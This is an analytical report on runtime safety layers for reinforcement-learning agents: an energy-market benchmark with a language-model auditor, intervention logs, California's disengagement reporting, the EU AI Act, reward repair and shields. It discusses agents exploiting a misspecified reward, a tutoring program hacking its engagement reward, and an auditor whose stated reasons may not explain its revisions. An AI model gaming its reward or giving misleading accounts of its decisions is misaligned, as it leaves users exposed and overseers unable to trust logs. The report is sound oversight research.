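$$\frac{0.2012 - 0.1901}{0.2012 - 0.1146} = \frac{0.0111}{0.0866} \approx 0.13$$

The layer removed about 13 per cent of the rise in artificial liquidity. It lowered artificial liquidity by 0.0261 MWh for PPO, 0.0054 MWh for DQN and 0.0017 MWh for SAC, so nearly four-fifths of the total reduction came from PPO. It had even less effect on the violation rate, which had risen from 0.4557 to 0.4858 with the change of reward and fell only to 0.4843 with the layer.

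Restoring the physics penalty, without the layer, lowers artificial liquidity almost eight times as much as adding the layer does. The benchmark's fixed setting, which uses no learning and no auditor, produced 0.1803 MWh of artificial liquidity a day, less than any of the three badly trained agents produced with the layer.

Ou and colleagues also compare the rise itself with and without the layer, and this comparison makes the layer look better. Without the layer, the change of reward raises mean artificial liquidity by 0.0866 MWh. With the layer, the rise is 0.0720 MWh, which is 0.0146 MWh or 17 per cent smaller. But the second rise starts from a higher level, because the layer had slightly increased artificial liquidity under the correct reward, from 0.1146 to 0.1181. The apparent improvement has two parts:

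$$0.0146 = \underbrace{(0.2012 - 0.1901)}_{0.0111} + \underbrace{(0.1181 - 0.1146)}_{0.0035}$$

Only the 0.0111 is a reduction in harm. The other 0.0035, about a quarter of the total, comes from the layer doing worse with the well-trained agents. A layer that did nothing for the badly trained agents and raised the well-trained ones to 0.2012 as well would bring the rise to zero and look perfect.

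The worse starting point accounts for more than four-fifths of SAC's apparent improvement and about two-thirds of DQN's. For PPO, the comparison understates the improvement because the layer also lowered artificial liquidity under the correct reward. The difference between the two rises is 0.0187 MWh, while the actual reduction is 0.0261 MWh.

### One audited hour

Ou and colleagues print one audit in full, for a PPO agent trained on the wrong reward, at 3 p.m. on a simulated day. The measure of physical violations was 0.14, above that day's threshold, so the layer sent the agent's proposed action to the auditor. The auditor raised the reward ratio from 0.049 to 0.050, and cut the liquidity ratio from 0.931 to 0.200 and the burn rate from 0.200 to 0. Its stated reason was that the market should limit its exposure to unsafe supply.

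Artificial liquidity is $\ell \beta X$, with $\beta = (\alpha + \ell)/0.98$. The proposed action gives

$$\beta = \frac{0.049 + 0.931}{0.98} = 1, \qquad \ell\beta X = 0.931\,X$$

and the revised action gives

$$\beta = \frac{0.050 + 0.200}{0.98} = 0.255, \qquad \ell\beta X = 0.051\,X$$

The revision therefore removes about 95 per cent of the artificial liquidity in that hour, regardless of the amount of false generation $X$. This is more than the 79 per cent fall in the liquidity ratio because the ratio appears twice in the formula.

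The revision also keeps out 79 per cent of the genuine energy that would have entered the pool. With 0.20 MWh of verified and 0.02 MWh of false generation, it would exclude 0.018 MWh of false energy and 0.146 MWh of genuine energy. The market could spare some of this energy, because verified supply was nearly three times demand, based on the logged supply gap of 1.97 and the trigger's formula. But a ratio of 0.200 admits only enough verified energy to cover about 60 per cent of demand, so the factories have to draw the rest from energy already in the pool.

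The auditor made this worse by cutting the burn rate, because a rate of 0.200 would have held demand to 84 per cent of normal. A milder revision that kept the burn rate at 0.200, with a liquidity ratio of 0.283, would have let verified energy cover all of that hour's demand and still cut artificial liquidity by 90 per cent.

### Why the average effect is so small

The layer can remove 95 per cent of the harm in one hour, but it removed 6 per cent of the total for the three agents together (0.0111 of 0.2012 MWh). Ou and colleagues don't break the results down by hour, so the reason for the difference has to be inferred from their averages.

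The planner's upper bounds seem to have been very loose. With the layer in place, all three agents still reached liquidity ratios of about 0.90 in their highest hours, so the planner probably set the limit near 0.90 on many days. The next table applies the formula to an agent that outputs a liquidity ratio of 0.93 and a reward ratio of 0.05, as PPO often did.

| Upper limit on the liquidity ratio | Artificial liquidity removed | Real energy kept out of the pool |
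|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 46% |
| 0.20 | 95% | 79% |

A limit of 0.90 has little effect on even the highest proposals, and usually none on those from SAC and DQN, which averaged 0.76. The executed actions are consistent with this explanation. With the layer, PPO's average liquidity ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.80, DQN's fell from 0.76 to 0.75, and SAC's didn't change.

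A layer would have to remove 43 per cent of the mean artificial liquidity to bring it back to its level under the correct reward. A fixed limit of 0.50 might have been enough, since it would remove about half of the artificial liquidity at the average settings of SAC and DQN, and more from PPO. It would also keep about a third of SAC's and DQN's real energy out of the pool. This is a rough estimate that treats every hour as average, and nobody has run the experiment.

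The auditor also reviewed only 27 to 30 per cent of hours, fewer than under the correct reward, and made revisions in most of them. For PPO, it made revisions in about 23 per cent of all hours. If false generation were spread evenly over the day and every revision were as drastic as the printed example, the audits alone would have removed about 21 per cent of PPO's artificial liquidity. The whole layer, including clipping, actually removed 12 per cent.

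The printed revision, which Ou and colleagues call representative, must have been much larger than usual. It moved the three settings by a total of 0.932. Averaged over all hours, the layer moved PPO's settings by 0.111, DQN's by 0.042 and SAC's by 0.021. Even if all of SAC's change came from the hours that the auditor revised, the average revision would be only about 0.09, a tenth of the printed one.

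The layer may not have been responding closely to false generation. It raised the average liquidity ratios of both PPO and DQN under the correct reward and lowered them under the wrong one. A layer that pulled every agent towards the middle of the range would produce this pattern. It would slightly harm a cautious agent and slightly help a reckless one, which is roughly what happened to artificial liquidity. The planner doesn't seem to have become stricter with the worse agents either, since its average threshold for violations was 0.142 under the correct reward and 0.144 under the wrong one.

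The agents also could not learn from the corrections, because the layer was absent during training. After the auditor cut PPO's proposed 0.93 to 0.20, PPO could propose 0.93 again the next hour. *MC-CPO* (2026) describes the same arrangement with a simulated tutoring program whose reward for engagement could be exploited. The program learned to use the exploit almost every time, earning a return of 0.999 out of a possible 1. A filter that acted only during evaluation did not change this learned behaviour. Training under a constraint reduced use of the exploit to nearly zero, and the return fell to 0.600.

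### How far the result can be trusted

Ou and colleagues conclude that the layer cannot fully compensate for a misspecified reward. Their figures support this for the layer they built but not for action limits in general, because the paper reports no run with tighter bounds or with a rule-based layer. Singha suggests combining safety constraints with training that treats the reward as uncertain. This assumes that the constraints are well specified, which is hardly true of an upper bound of 0.90.

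Each agent was also trained with only three random seeds, so even 90 simulated days are weak evidence of what another training run would have produced. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the number of seeds by training eight algorithms on eight simulated movement tasks with 20 seeds each. With three seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended on average about 40 per cent of the mean to either side, compared with 22 per cent with five seeds. Three seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

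The comparison with and without the layer is more reliable than those percentages suggest, since both runs use the same trained policy on the same simulated day. But the size of the effect depends on which policies training happened to produce. Most of the effect comes from PPO, which also had the most variable results under the correct reward (mean 0.145 MWh, standard deviation 0.084 MWh). If PPO had settled on a liquidity ratio near 0.76, as the other two agents did, the layer might have had almost no effect.

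All the results come from one simulator, one month of weather and one language model with fixed prompts. The planted reports follow a script, whereas a real attacker could watch which reports get through and adapt. Ou and colleagues tested several detectors on the same 1,800 reports for their earlier prototype, and a simple statistical check for outliers caught every planted report without rejecting a genuine one. They warn that scripted fakes can be unusually easy to tell apart from real data. Within this benchmark, though, a layer that discarded the flagged reports before the market counted them would reduce $X$, and therefore artificial liquidity, to zero at any liquidity ratio and under either reward. The planner and auditor could not discard reports, because they could change only the same three numbers as the agent.

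The fault in the reward was also extreme, since Ou and colleagues removed the physics penalty entirely. A designer who knows about false reports is more likely to include a penalty but give it too little weight. The experiment didn't test intermediate weights, so it can't show whether the layer would offset a larger share of a smaller mistake.

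## What an intervention log can tell an overseer

Ou and colleagues could measure artificial liquidity because they had planted the false reports themselves. The operator of a real market has no list of the fakes and has to judge the agent largely by its intervention log. The benchmark's log covers 12,960 hours, half of them under each reward. An operator who had only this log would probably have thought that the agents trained on the wrong reward were better.

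### What an entry should contain

The audit from 3 p.m. that Ou and colleagues print in full has most of the fields that a useful entry needs.

| Field | In the 3 p.m. entry | What an overseer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| State | Verified supply nearly three times demand | Was the situation unusual? |
| Trigger | Violation measure of 0.14 | Why did this hour go to the auditor? |
| Proposed action | (0.049, 0.931, 0.200) | What would the agent have done? |
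| Executed action | (0.050, 0.200, 0) | What did the market carry out? |
| Size of change | 0.932 | How far apart were agent and layer? |
| Reason | Limit exposure to unsafe supply | How did the auditor justify the change? |
| Version of the rules | Not printed | Which bounds and thresholds applied? |

The size of the change is 0.932, the sum of the three differences (0.001 + 0.731 + 0.200). But the layer can change an action twice, first by clipping it to the planner's bounds and then through the auditor, and the printed entry shows only the original and final actions. If the bounds that day capped the liquidity ratio at 0.90 and the burn rate at 0.15, as they seem to have done on many days, clipping accounts for 0.082 of the change and the auditor for 0.850. An entry should therefore also include the action after clipping.

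Even the proposed action in the log may differ slightly from the policy's original output. The benchmark scales down the reward and liquidity ratios whenever they add up to more than 0.98. Ratios of 0.05 and 0.95 add up to 1, so they become 0.049 and 0.931, the values in the entry. The policy therefore probably output a reward ratio of 0.05, and the logged change from 0.049 to 0.050 only undid the scaling.

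The version of the rules matters because the planner sets new thresholds every day. In the runs under the wrong reward, the log marks 68 to 70 per cent of hours as not triggered. But when Ou and colleagues checked afterwards, the shortage trigger held in 44 per cent of all hours, so it must have held in at least 12 per cent of hours that the log marks as not triggered. Perhaps the later check used different thresholds. An operator can tell whether it did only if they know which rules applied in each hour.

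*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for software that coordinates clinical care, has a procedure for changing thresholds. Every adjustable threshold has a declared range with a version number, a board must approve any change, and the registry rejects values outside the range. Other rules are fixed, including the requirements to log every verdict and never to treat an unresolved doubt as approval.

Nobody should be able to rewrite old log entries, either. The system in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) adds exactly one entry for each completed step and never alters an earlier one. When a reviewer decides an escalated case, the new entry points back to the step that raised it. The earlier prototype of the energy market links its entries in a chain. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents,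 so altering an old entry breaks the chain. An auditor can follow a report through the checks, the planner's decision and the market update to the final payment. But the chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and Ou and colleagues note that users of the prototype still have to trust the planner.

### Four ways to summarise a log

Nobody reads 12,960 entries one by one, so overseers rely on summaries. For a log of $N$ hours, three common ones are

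$$\text{audit rate} = \frac{N_{\text{audited}}}{N}, \qquad \text{revision rate} = \frac{N_{\text{revised}}}{N_{\text{audited}}}, \qquad \text{modification rate} = \frac{N_{\text{changed}}}{N}$$

$N_{\text{changed}}$ includes every hour in which the executed action differs from the proposed one, whether through clipping or through the auditor. The fourth summary is the average distance between the two actions:

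$$\delta_t = \lVert \tilde a_t - a_t \rVert_1$$

Suppose the auditor reviews 8 of 24 hours and revises 6 of them, and clipping alone changes another 6. The audit rate is 33 per cent, the revision rate 75 per cent and the modification rate 50 per cent. If the changes add up to 2.4, the mean distance over the 24 hours is 0.1.

A rising distance suggests that the policy fits the rules less well than before. The policy may have met conditions unlike those in its training, someone may have retrained it, or the planner may have tightened the bounds, which the version field would show. A falling distance is harder to interpret, because the agent may be behaving better or the layer may be letting more through.

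The distance also weights all three settings equally, although their effects differ. With a reward ratio of 0.05, cutting the liquidity ratio from 0.93 to 0.73 gives a distance of 0.2 and removes over a third of the artificial liquidity in that hour. Cutting the burn rate from 0.20 to 0 gives the same distance but removes none of it.

### Fewer interventions, more harm

Each cell in the next table gives the figure under the correct reward, then under the wrong one.

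| Agent | Audit rate | Revision rate | Modification rate | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.4% → 27.3% | 96.1% → 83.2% | 98.7% → 99.1% | 0.164 → 0.111 |
| SAC | 34.2% → 27.4% | 96.6% → 87.6% | 52.4% → 29.4% | 0.059 → 0.021 |
| DQN | 37.2% → 29.7% | 95.8% → 89.2% | 51.8% → 49.0% | 0.084 → 0.042 |

Under the wrong reward, every intervention figure fell except PPO's modification rate. The auditor's revisions fell by 28 per cent, from about 2,200 under the correct reward to 1,580, and the mean distance fell by 43 per cent. But artificial liquidity with the layer in place was 61 per cent higher.

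Ou and colleagues don't explain the lower audit rate, but their trigger counts suggest that it fell mainly because the soft trigger for instability held less often. That trigger held in 20 per cent of hours under the correct reward and 6 per cent under the wrong one. The shortage trigger was equally common under both. The triggers for violations and slippage each became rarer by about one percentage point on average, too little to explain a seven-point fall in the audit rate, though slippage may have contributed more for PPO. The agents trained with the wrong reward held a high liquidity ratio hour after hour, so their settings rarely jumped.

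The three hard triggers could hardly have detected the change, because they seem to depend on the market's incoming data, not on the agent's actions. Violations and shortages come from the generation reports and demand, and slippage in the benchmark's data files is computed from verified generation. The violation trigger's frequency varies a little between runs, but it closely follows the planner's average threshold. That leaves only the instability trigger to respond to the agent, and an agent that proposes 0.93 all day doesn't set it off. A trigger on the estimated artificial liquidity would have responded to the setting's level as well as its jumps.

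PPO's modification rate of about 99 per cent is no better a guide, because it counts every hour in which the layer changed at least one number, by any amount. At 3 p.m. the layer raised the reward ratio from 0.049 to 0.050, which has practically no effect on artificial liquidity, and cut the liquidity ratio from 0.931 to 0.200, which removes nearly all of it. Together these count as one modification, and the first change alone would have counted as one too.

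The rate is probably so high because PPO often picks values at the ends of the permitted range, such as a liquidity ratio of 0.200 or 0.931. The planner's bounds are usually a little narrower, so the layer clips PPO's actions almost every hour. SAC stays further from the ends, and under the wrong reward the layer changed only 29 per cent of its actions, although SAC produced nearly as much artificial liquidity as PPO. An overseer would learn more from a count of changes above a minimum size, or from an estimate of how much false energy each change kept out.

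### Whether the stated reason explains the decision

An operator can check the auditor's reason in the 3 p.m. entry as a claim about the market, and it is correct. The violation measure was above the threshold, and a lower liquidity ratio reduces the exposure to unsafe supply. But this doesn't establish that the model made the revision for that reason.

The logged reason may not be why the auditor made the revision. The market executes only the numbers, so a revision goes through whether its reason is true or invented. The order of the reply may also matter. Ou and colleagues list its fields as decision, final action, risk assessment and reason. If the language model fills them in that order, it generates the reason after the numbers are already set. The reason also doesn't explain why the auditor cut the burn rate to zero, which does nothing about unsafe supply.

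An operator can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. For example, the operator could give the auditor the same hour's data again with a violation measure of 0 instead of 0.14. If the auditor still cuts the liquidity ratio to 0.200, the violations did not cause the cut. The operator would have to repeat the test many times because the hosted model may answer the same prompt differently. Without such a test, the stated reason is evidence that a justification exists, but only weak evidence of what caused the revision.

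In *CrossAudit* (2026), one vendor's language model audits scientific work by another vendor's model. The auditor can block work only if it cites a sufficiently serious rule from a versioned rulebook. Missing evidence counts as a finding, and the auditor must escalate any matter that the evidence and the rules don't cover. Citations make the auditor's reasons easier to check, because a person can look up the rule and see whether it applies. But a decision based on a wrong citation stands until someone disputes it, and even a correct citation doesn't prove that the rule led the model to its decision.

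### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars have produced a public intervention log on a much larger scale. Under rules dating from 2014, companies testing them on California's roads had to report each *disengagement* to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology had failed or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For driverless cars, the definition covered deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

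The annual report gave the type of road, the party that ended autonomous driving, a plain-language description of the cause and the miles driven each month. No required field recorded what the car had been about to do, the equivalent of a runtime layer's proposed action. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis that found many of the descriptions lacked the detail needed to reconstruct the event.

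The lowest disengagement rate in 2019, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), was 76 per million miles. These rates are an unreliable way to rank companies, because some companies left out takeovers they considered unnecessary in hindsight, and because a rate can fall just from test drivers coming to trust the car. Suppose a car gets into 20 dangerous situations in 100,000 miles. A nervous driver takes over 60 times, including in all 20 of those situations. A trusting driver takes over in only 12 of them and leaves the car to handle the other 8. The trusting driver's company reports one-fifth the rate for the same car, even though its testing was more dangerous.

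The definition left room for such differences. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule never specified what "immediate" control or "safe operation" meant. Companies also drove in different places, and a driver has fewer reasons to take over in a thousand miles of empty motorway than in a thousand miles of central San Francisco. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a comparison needs matching driving conditions, event definitions and recording methods, as well as mileage.

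California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) announced the disengagement reports for the year to November 2025 and described them as not designed for comparing companies. The reports also excluded simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Waymo, the only robotaxi company with such a permit, carried passengers for 32.3 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and much of that driving is probably missing from the disengagement figures.

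On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that abolish the disengagement reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead:

- *System failures*, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the car from driving reliably.
- *Immobilizations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.
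- *Hard braking* during testing, on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The car must lose at least 3 metres per second of speed and slow by more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer.
- *Miles driven*, in testing and in commercial service.
- *Crashes*, in the federal format and whatever permit the company holds.

The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting gave no meaningful insight into safety, and that companies will now send operational data monthly or quarterly. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine one, but the text of the rule was narrower. Companies very likely also differed on what to count.

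The new reports give more information about consequences. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had learned of such stoppages only from social media and the news. An immobilization report must now state how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.

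But the new system-failure report can also leave out interventions, because a policy that does what its training rewarded is not malfunctioning, even if the reward was wrong. If a test driver takes over because a fully working car is about to make a reckless turn, there may be no malfunction, hard braking or crash to report.

### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Article 12 lists required fields only for some systems that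 identify people remotely by biometric data. A log without proposed actions might therefore comply, although it would not show most of what a runtime layer does.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A language-model auditor can assist these people but can't replace them, because the article requires human oversight.

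The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk uses such as those in energy supply, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than 2 December 2027 and the second to no later than 2 August 2028. The binding dates depend on how much of that proposal has become law, so an operator should check the Act's current consolidated text.

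### From the log to a better reward

A log can also show where the reward is wrong. If the policy keeps proposing a liquidity ratio of 0.93 when violations are high, and the auditor keeps cutting it, the reward may lack a term for violations. One such correction means little, but hundreds in the same direction under the same conditions are a good reason to examine the reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the repair. They keep the faulty reward $\hat R$ and learn a correction $g$, which depends on the state, the action and the next state $s'$:

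$$\hat R_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = \hat R(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, such as the previous controller.
3. Ask people which of two runs they prefer, one from each policy.
4. Fit $g$ to their answers.

The fit assumes that the chance of someone preferring run A to run B depends on the difference between their total rewards:

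$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_{\text{new}}(A) - \hat R_{\text{new}}(B))}}$$

Suppose run B fills the pool with false energy and earns 1.0 under the faulty reward, while the more cautious run A earns 0.2. The formula gives a 31 per cent chance that people prefer A. If they do, the method has to raise A's reward or lower B's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering B's, because faulty rewards usually overvalue bad behaviour. A correction of −2 for run B raises the predicted chance to 77 per cent. The method also keeps the correction $g$ close to zero on pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly, to preserve the parts that work.

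On several benchmarks with exploitable rewards, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a simulated judge made the comparisons, and real people may be less consistent.

An intervention log could give people runs to compare, but the auditor's revisions are a poor substitute for human judgement. Under the correct reward, the layer did not lower artificial liquidity on average, so an agent trained on the revisions might only have learned to copy the auditor's usual changes.

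People can only judge a run if they know what happened after each action. In the energy market, the operator would have to record how much energy arrived, how much demand went unmet and which generation reports later proved false. These data should come from a source that the agent's reward doesn't depend on, such as meter inspections, and should also cover hours without an intervention. Even then, the operator sees only the consequences of the executed action. A simulator can replay the same hour with the proposed action, but in a real market the operator has to estimate what that action would have done.

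Inspecting every hour would be expensive, but the operator can estimate how many harmful hours the auditor missed by inspecting a random sample of the hours that nobody reviewed. Under the wrong reward, there were about 4,660 such hours. If inspectors checked 100 of them and found harm in 12, the estimate would be about 560 missed hours.

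## Shields that block actions by a model of the environment

To build a shield, an engineer writes down a safety rule and a model of how the environment responds to each action. A program then calculates which actions keep the risk of breaking the rule below a chosen threshold. The energy-market layer instead took its limits from a language model, and nobody could work out beforehand how much false energy those limits would let through.

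### Computing a shield for a slippery floor

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a floor with three rows of tiles and a pit of lava to the south. The northern row is dry. The middle row and the edge row, which borders the lava, are slippery, so one move in ten fails on them and the robot slides one row south instead. The safety rule is that the robot must never touch the lava.

For each row $s$, the program computes $x_h(s)$, the lowest achievable probability of touching the lava within $h$ steps. This is the probability under the most careful policy possible. It equals 1 in the lava, and everywhere else $x_0$ is 0. The risk of an action is the average of these values over the places it may lead to:

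$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a \text{risk}_h(s,a)$$

$P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the model's probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. With one step to go, the edge row has a risk of 0.1 and the middle row has none. With two steps, the middle row has a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because two slips in a row end in the lava. With three steps, the edge row's risk rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. After a few more rounds, the values settle at 0.110 for the edge row and 0.011 for the middle row, and the dry row stays at 0. The risk of each action follows from these values:

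| Row | Move north | Move east or west | Move south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | (wall) | 0 | 0.011 |
| Middle | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.110 |
| Edge | 0.110 | 0.199 | 1 |

The shield allows every action whose risk is no higher than a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$A_{\text{ok}}(s) = \{\, a : \text{risk}(s,a) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

With a threshold of 0.05, the robot may drive along the middle row but may not move south from it. With a threshold of 0.01, it can't leave the dry row. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software toolkit that includes this calculation. If no action meets the threshold, the toolkit's shield allows only the least risky one. With a threshold of 0.05, a robot that has slipped into the edge row therefore has to move north.

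The number of steps $h$ matters if there is no dry row to retreat to. On a floor that is slippery everywhere, the robot will eventually touch the lava, so every action has a risk of 1 over an unlimited time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, therefore recommends a limited look-ahead, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

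An engineer who doesn't know the probabilities, or who can't accept any risk, can treat each slip as the move of an opponent trying to get the robot into the lava. The program then works backwards from the lava. The edge row is dangerous because any move from it can end in the lava, and the middle row is dangerous because any move from it can end in the edge row. Only the dry row is safe, so the shield keeps the robot there.

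The threshold applies to each decision separately and doesn't limit the risk of a whole journey. Each attempt to drive east along the middle row has a 1 per cent chance of ending in the lava, even if the robot heads back north after every slip. Over 20 attempts, the chance is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18 per cent, although the shield approved each attempt at a risk of 2.1 per cent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accepts this weakness. The alternative is to count the risks the agent has already taken, which is harder to compute and can block an action because of an earlier risk that did no harm.

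### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which is a form of masking. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces a forbidden choice. In the middle row, with a threshold of 0.05, a pre-shield offers north, east and west. If an agent behind a post-shield proposes south, the shield replaces it with another action. Pranger and Könighofer let the user decide whether the replacement is a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest.

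A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, while a pre-shield needs one that accepts a list of forbidden actions. PPO and deep Q-learning both have versions that do.

### From the first shields to a toolkit

Shields began in 2015 as supervisors for ordinary control software, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018. As Krasowski and colleagues describe that version, the engineer writes the rule in a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until", and a program checks actions against the rule and a model of the environment. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none on the list is safe. The method only worked in small environments, because the computation grows exponentially with their size.

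By 2025, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods could handle models with billions of states. Even five drones on a grid of 100 cells have 10 billion possible arrangements, so engineers leave out of the model everything that doesn't affect safety, such as a drone's destination or the air temperature.

The review also shows how the threshold changes behaviour in a simulation where a drone delivers a parcel among buildings, with a 5 per cent chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the walls. With a look-ahead of 20 steps and a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round them. The two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and a higher reward than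 the zero-threshold shield or no shield.

Few people outside the field used shields, partly because they had to write the model in a specialist language and connect the result to their training software by hand. Pranger and Könighofer automate both steps for a family of grid worlds. In one, the agent has to move past lava to reach a goal, walking on tiles that tilt north or south. It slips in the direction of the tilt with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for touching the lava.

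They trained agents five times in each of three setups: with a threshold of 0.01, with a threshold of 0.001, and without a shield. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely touched the lava. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. The stricter threshold keeps the agent further from the lava. On the floor with three rows, the risk is ten times lower in the middle row than in the edge row, so making the threshold ten times stricter adds roughly one row of distance.

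In a second grid, an opponent patrolled the route. The shield used a threshold of 0 and the assumption that the opponent would always make the worst possible move. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

These experiments show that the software works, but they can't test what happens when a model is wrong, because the toolkit generates the grid and its model from the same definition. The toolkit also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small environments.

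### Replacement, projection and masking compared

However a program computes the allowed actions, the designer has to decide what happens to a forbidden one. Krasowski and colleagues compared three of the operations from the start of this report on two simulated balancing tasks. In the first, the agent has to keep a pendulum upright. In the second, it has to make a drone that can move up, down and sideways hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. For each task, they computed a set of states within which a known controller can always keep the system, as long as the disturbances stay within fixed bounds. All three operations used the same set, so any difference in the results comes from how they change the action.

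They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each. None of the protected agents ever left the safe states, whereas the unprotected agents still did so after training had settled. The operations differed in performance on the drone task:

| Operation | Result | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a random safe action | Highest average reward, fewest interventions | Needs a way to draw safe actions, or a fallback controller |
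| Projection onto the nearest safe action | Lower reward, more interventions | Rounding errors can leave the program without a solution |
| Masking | Lower average reward, mixed results between algorithms | With continuous actions, the allowed set has to be a simple box |

Projection probably did worse because the nearest safe action lies on the boundary of the allowed set. An agent at the boundary often has fewer safe actions in the next step, and after several unsafe proposals in a row it may have hardly any left. A random safe action usually lies further inside. The intervention figures for masking are less comparable because a masked agent never proposes a forbidden action. For masking, Krasowski and colleagues instead measured the size of the allowed set relative to its size at the resting point.

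They recommend replacement as the simplest choice for continuous actions, and masking when the agent picks from a short list of options. They acknowledge that two balancing tasks are a narrow basis for a general ranking. A designer who already has a working projection method may do better to keep it.

### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee is a mathematical proof about the model. It holds in the real environment only if the model is correct, the rule describes the danger, and the shield observes the state correctly. The slippery floor is an example of what goes wrong when one of these conditions fails.

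Suppose the robot really slips in three moves out of ten instead of one. Driving east along the middle row then has a risk of 19 per cent, but the shield still calculates 2.1 per cent and approves it. Tripling the slip rate multiplies the risk by about nine, because the robot has to slip twice to reach the lava. A model need not match the real system in every detail if it covers everything the system might do. Krasowski and colleagues allow engineers to simplify the model by assuming larger disturbances than really occur, but the shield then also blocks safe actions.

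A shield can also fail because its rule is incomplete. If there is a staircase at the end of the dry row and the rule covers only lava, the shield allows the robot to drive down the stairs. This can happen even if the model includes the staircase, because the rule doesn't classify it as unsafe.

If the robot's camera mistakes the middle row for the dry one, the shield calculates a risk of 1.1 per cent for moving south and allows the move, although the true risk is 11 per cent. Krasowski and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers also have to verify the perception system. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked as a collision but can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle.

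### Repairing the model during operation

Models of real environments are always wrong somewhere, which is a problem for shields that rely on them. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) addresses this with a shield that detects when its assumptions are violated and rewrites them.

One of their two examples is a pump in a mine. The rules require it to run when the water is high and to stay off when there is methane, because the pump could ignite the gas. Both rules can hold only if high water and methane never occur together, and the shield assumes that they don't. If they do, the repair has four steps:

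1. Weaken the assumption until it fits what has just happened. Here, the program drops it.
2. Check whether a controller can still satisfy all the rules. Here it can't.
3. Weaken the rules as little as possible. The pump now has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.
4. Compute a new shield from the new assumptions and rules.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it didn't. The reward penalized electricity use, wear from switching the pump, and high water.

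| Controller in the changed mine | Average reward | Episodes that kept the repaired rules | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% | none |
| Agent with a fixed shield | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| Agent with a repairing shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |
| Fixed controller with the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% | none |

An agent with the repairing shield loses little reward compared with one using the fixed shield, and it does much better than a fixed controller that follows the same rules. But the success rate measures compliance with the repaired rules. The original rules also required the pump to run when there was both high water and methane, and the repairing shield no longer enforces this. That choice is right if an explosion is worse than a flood, which Georgescu and colleagues assume, but it can't be derived from the logic alone.

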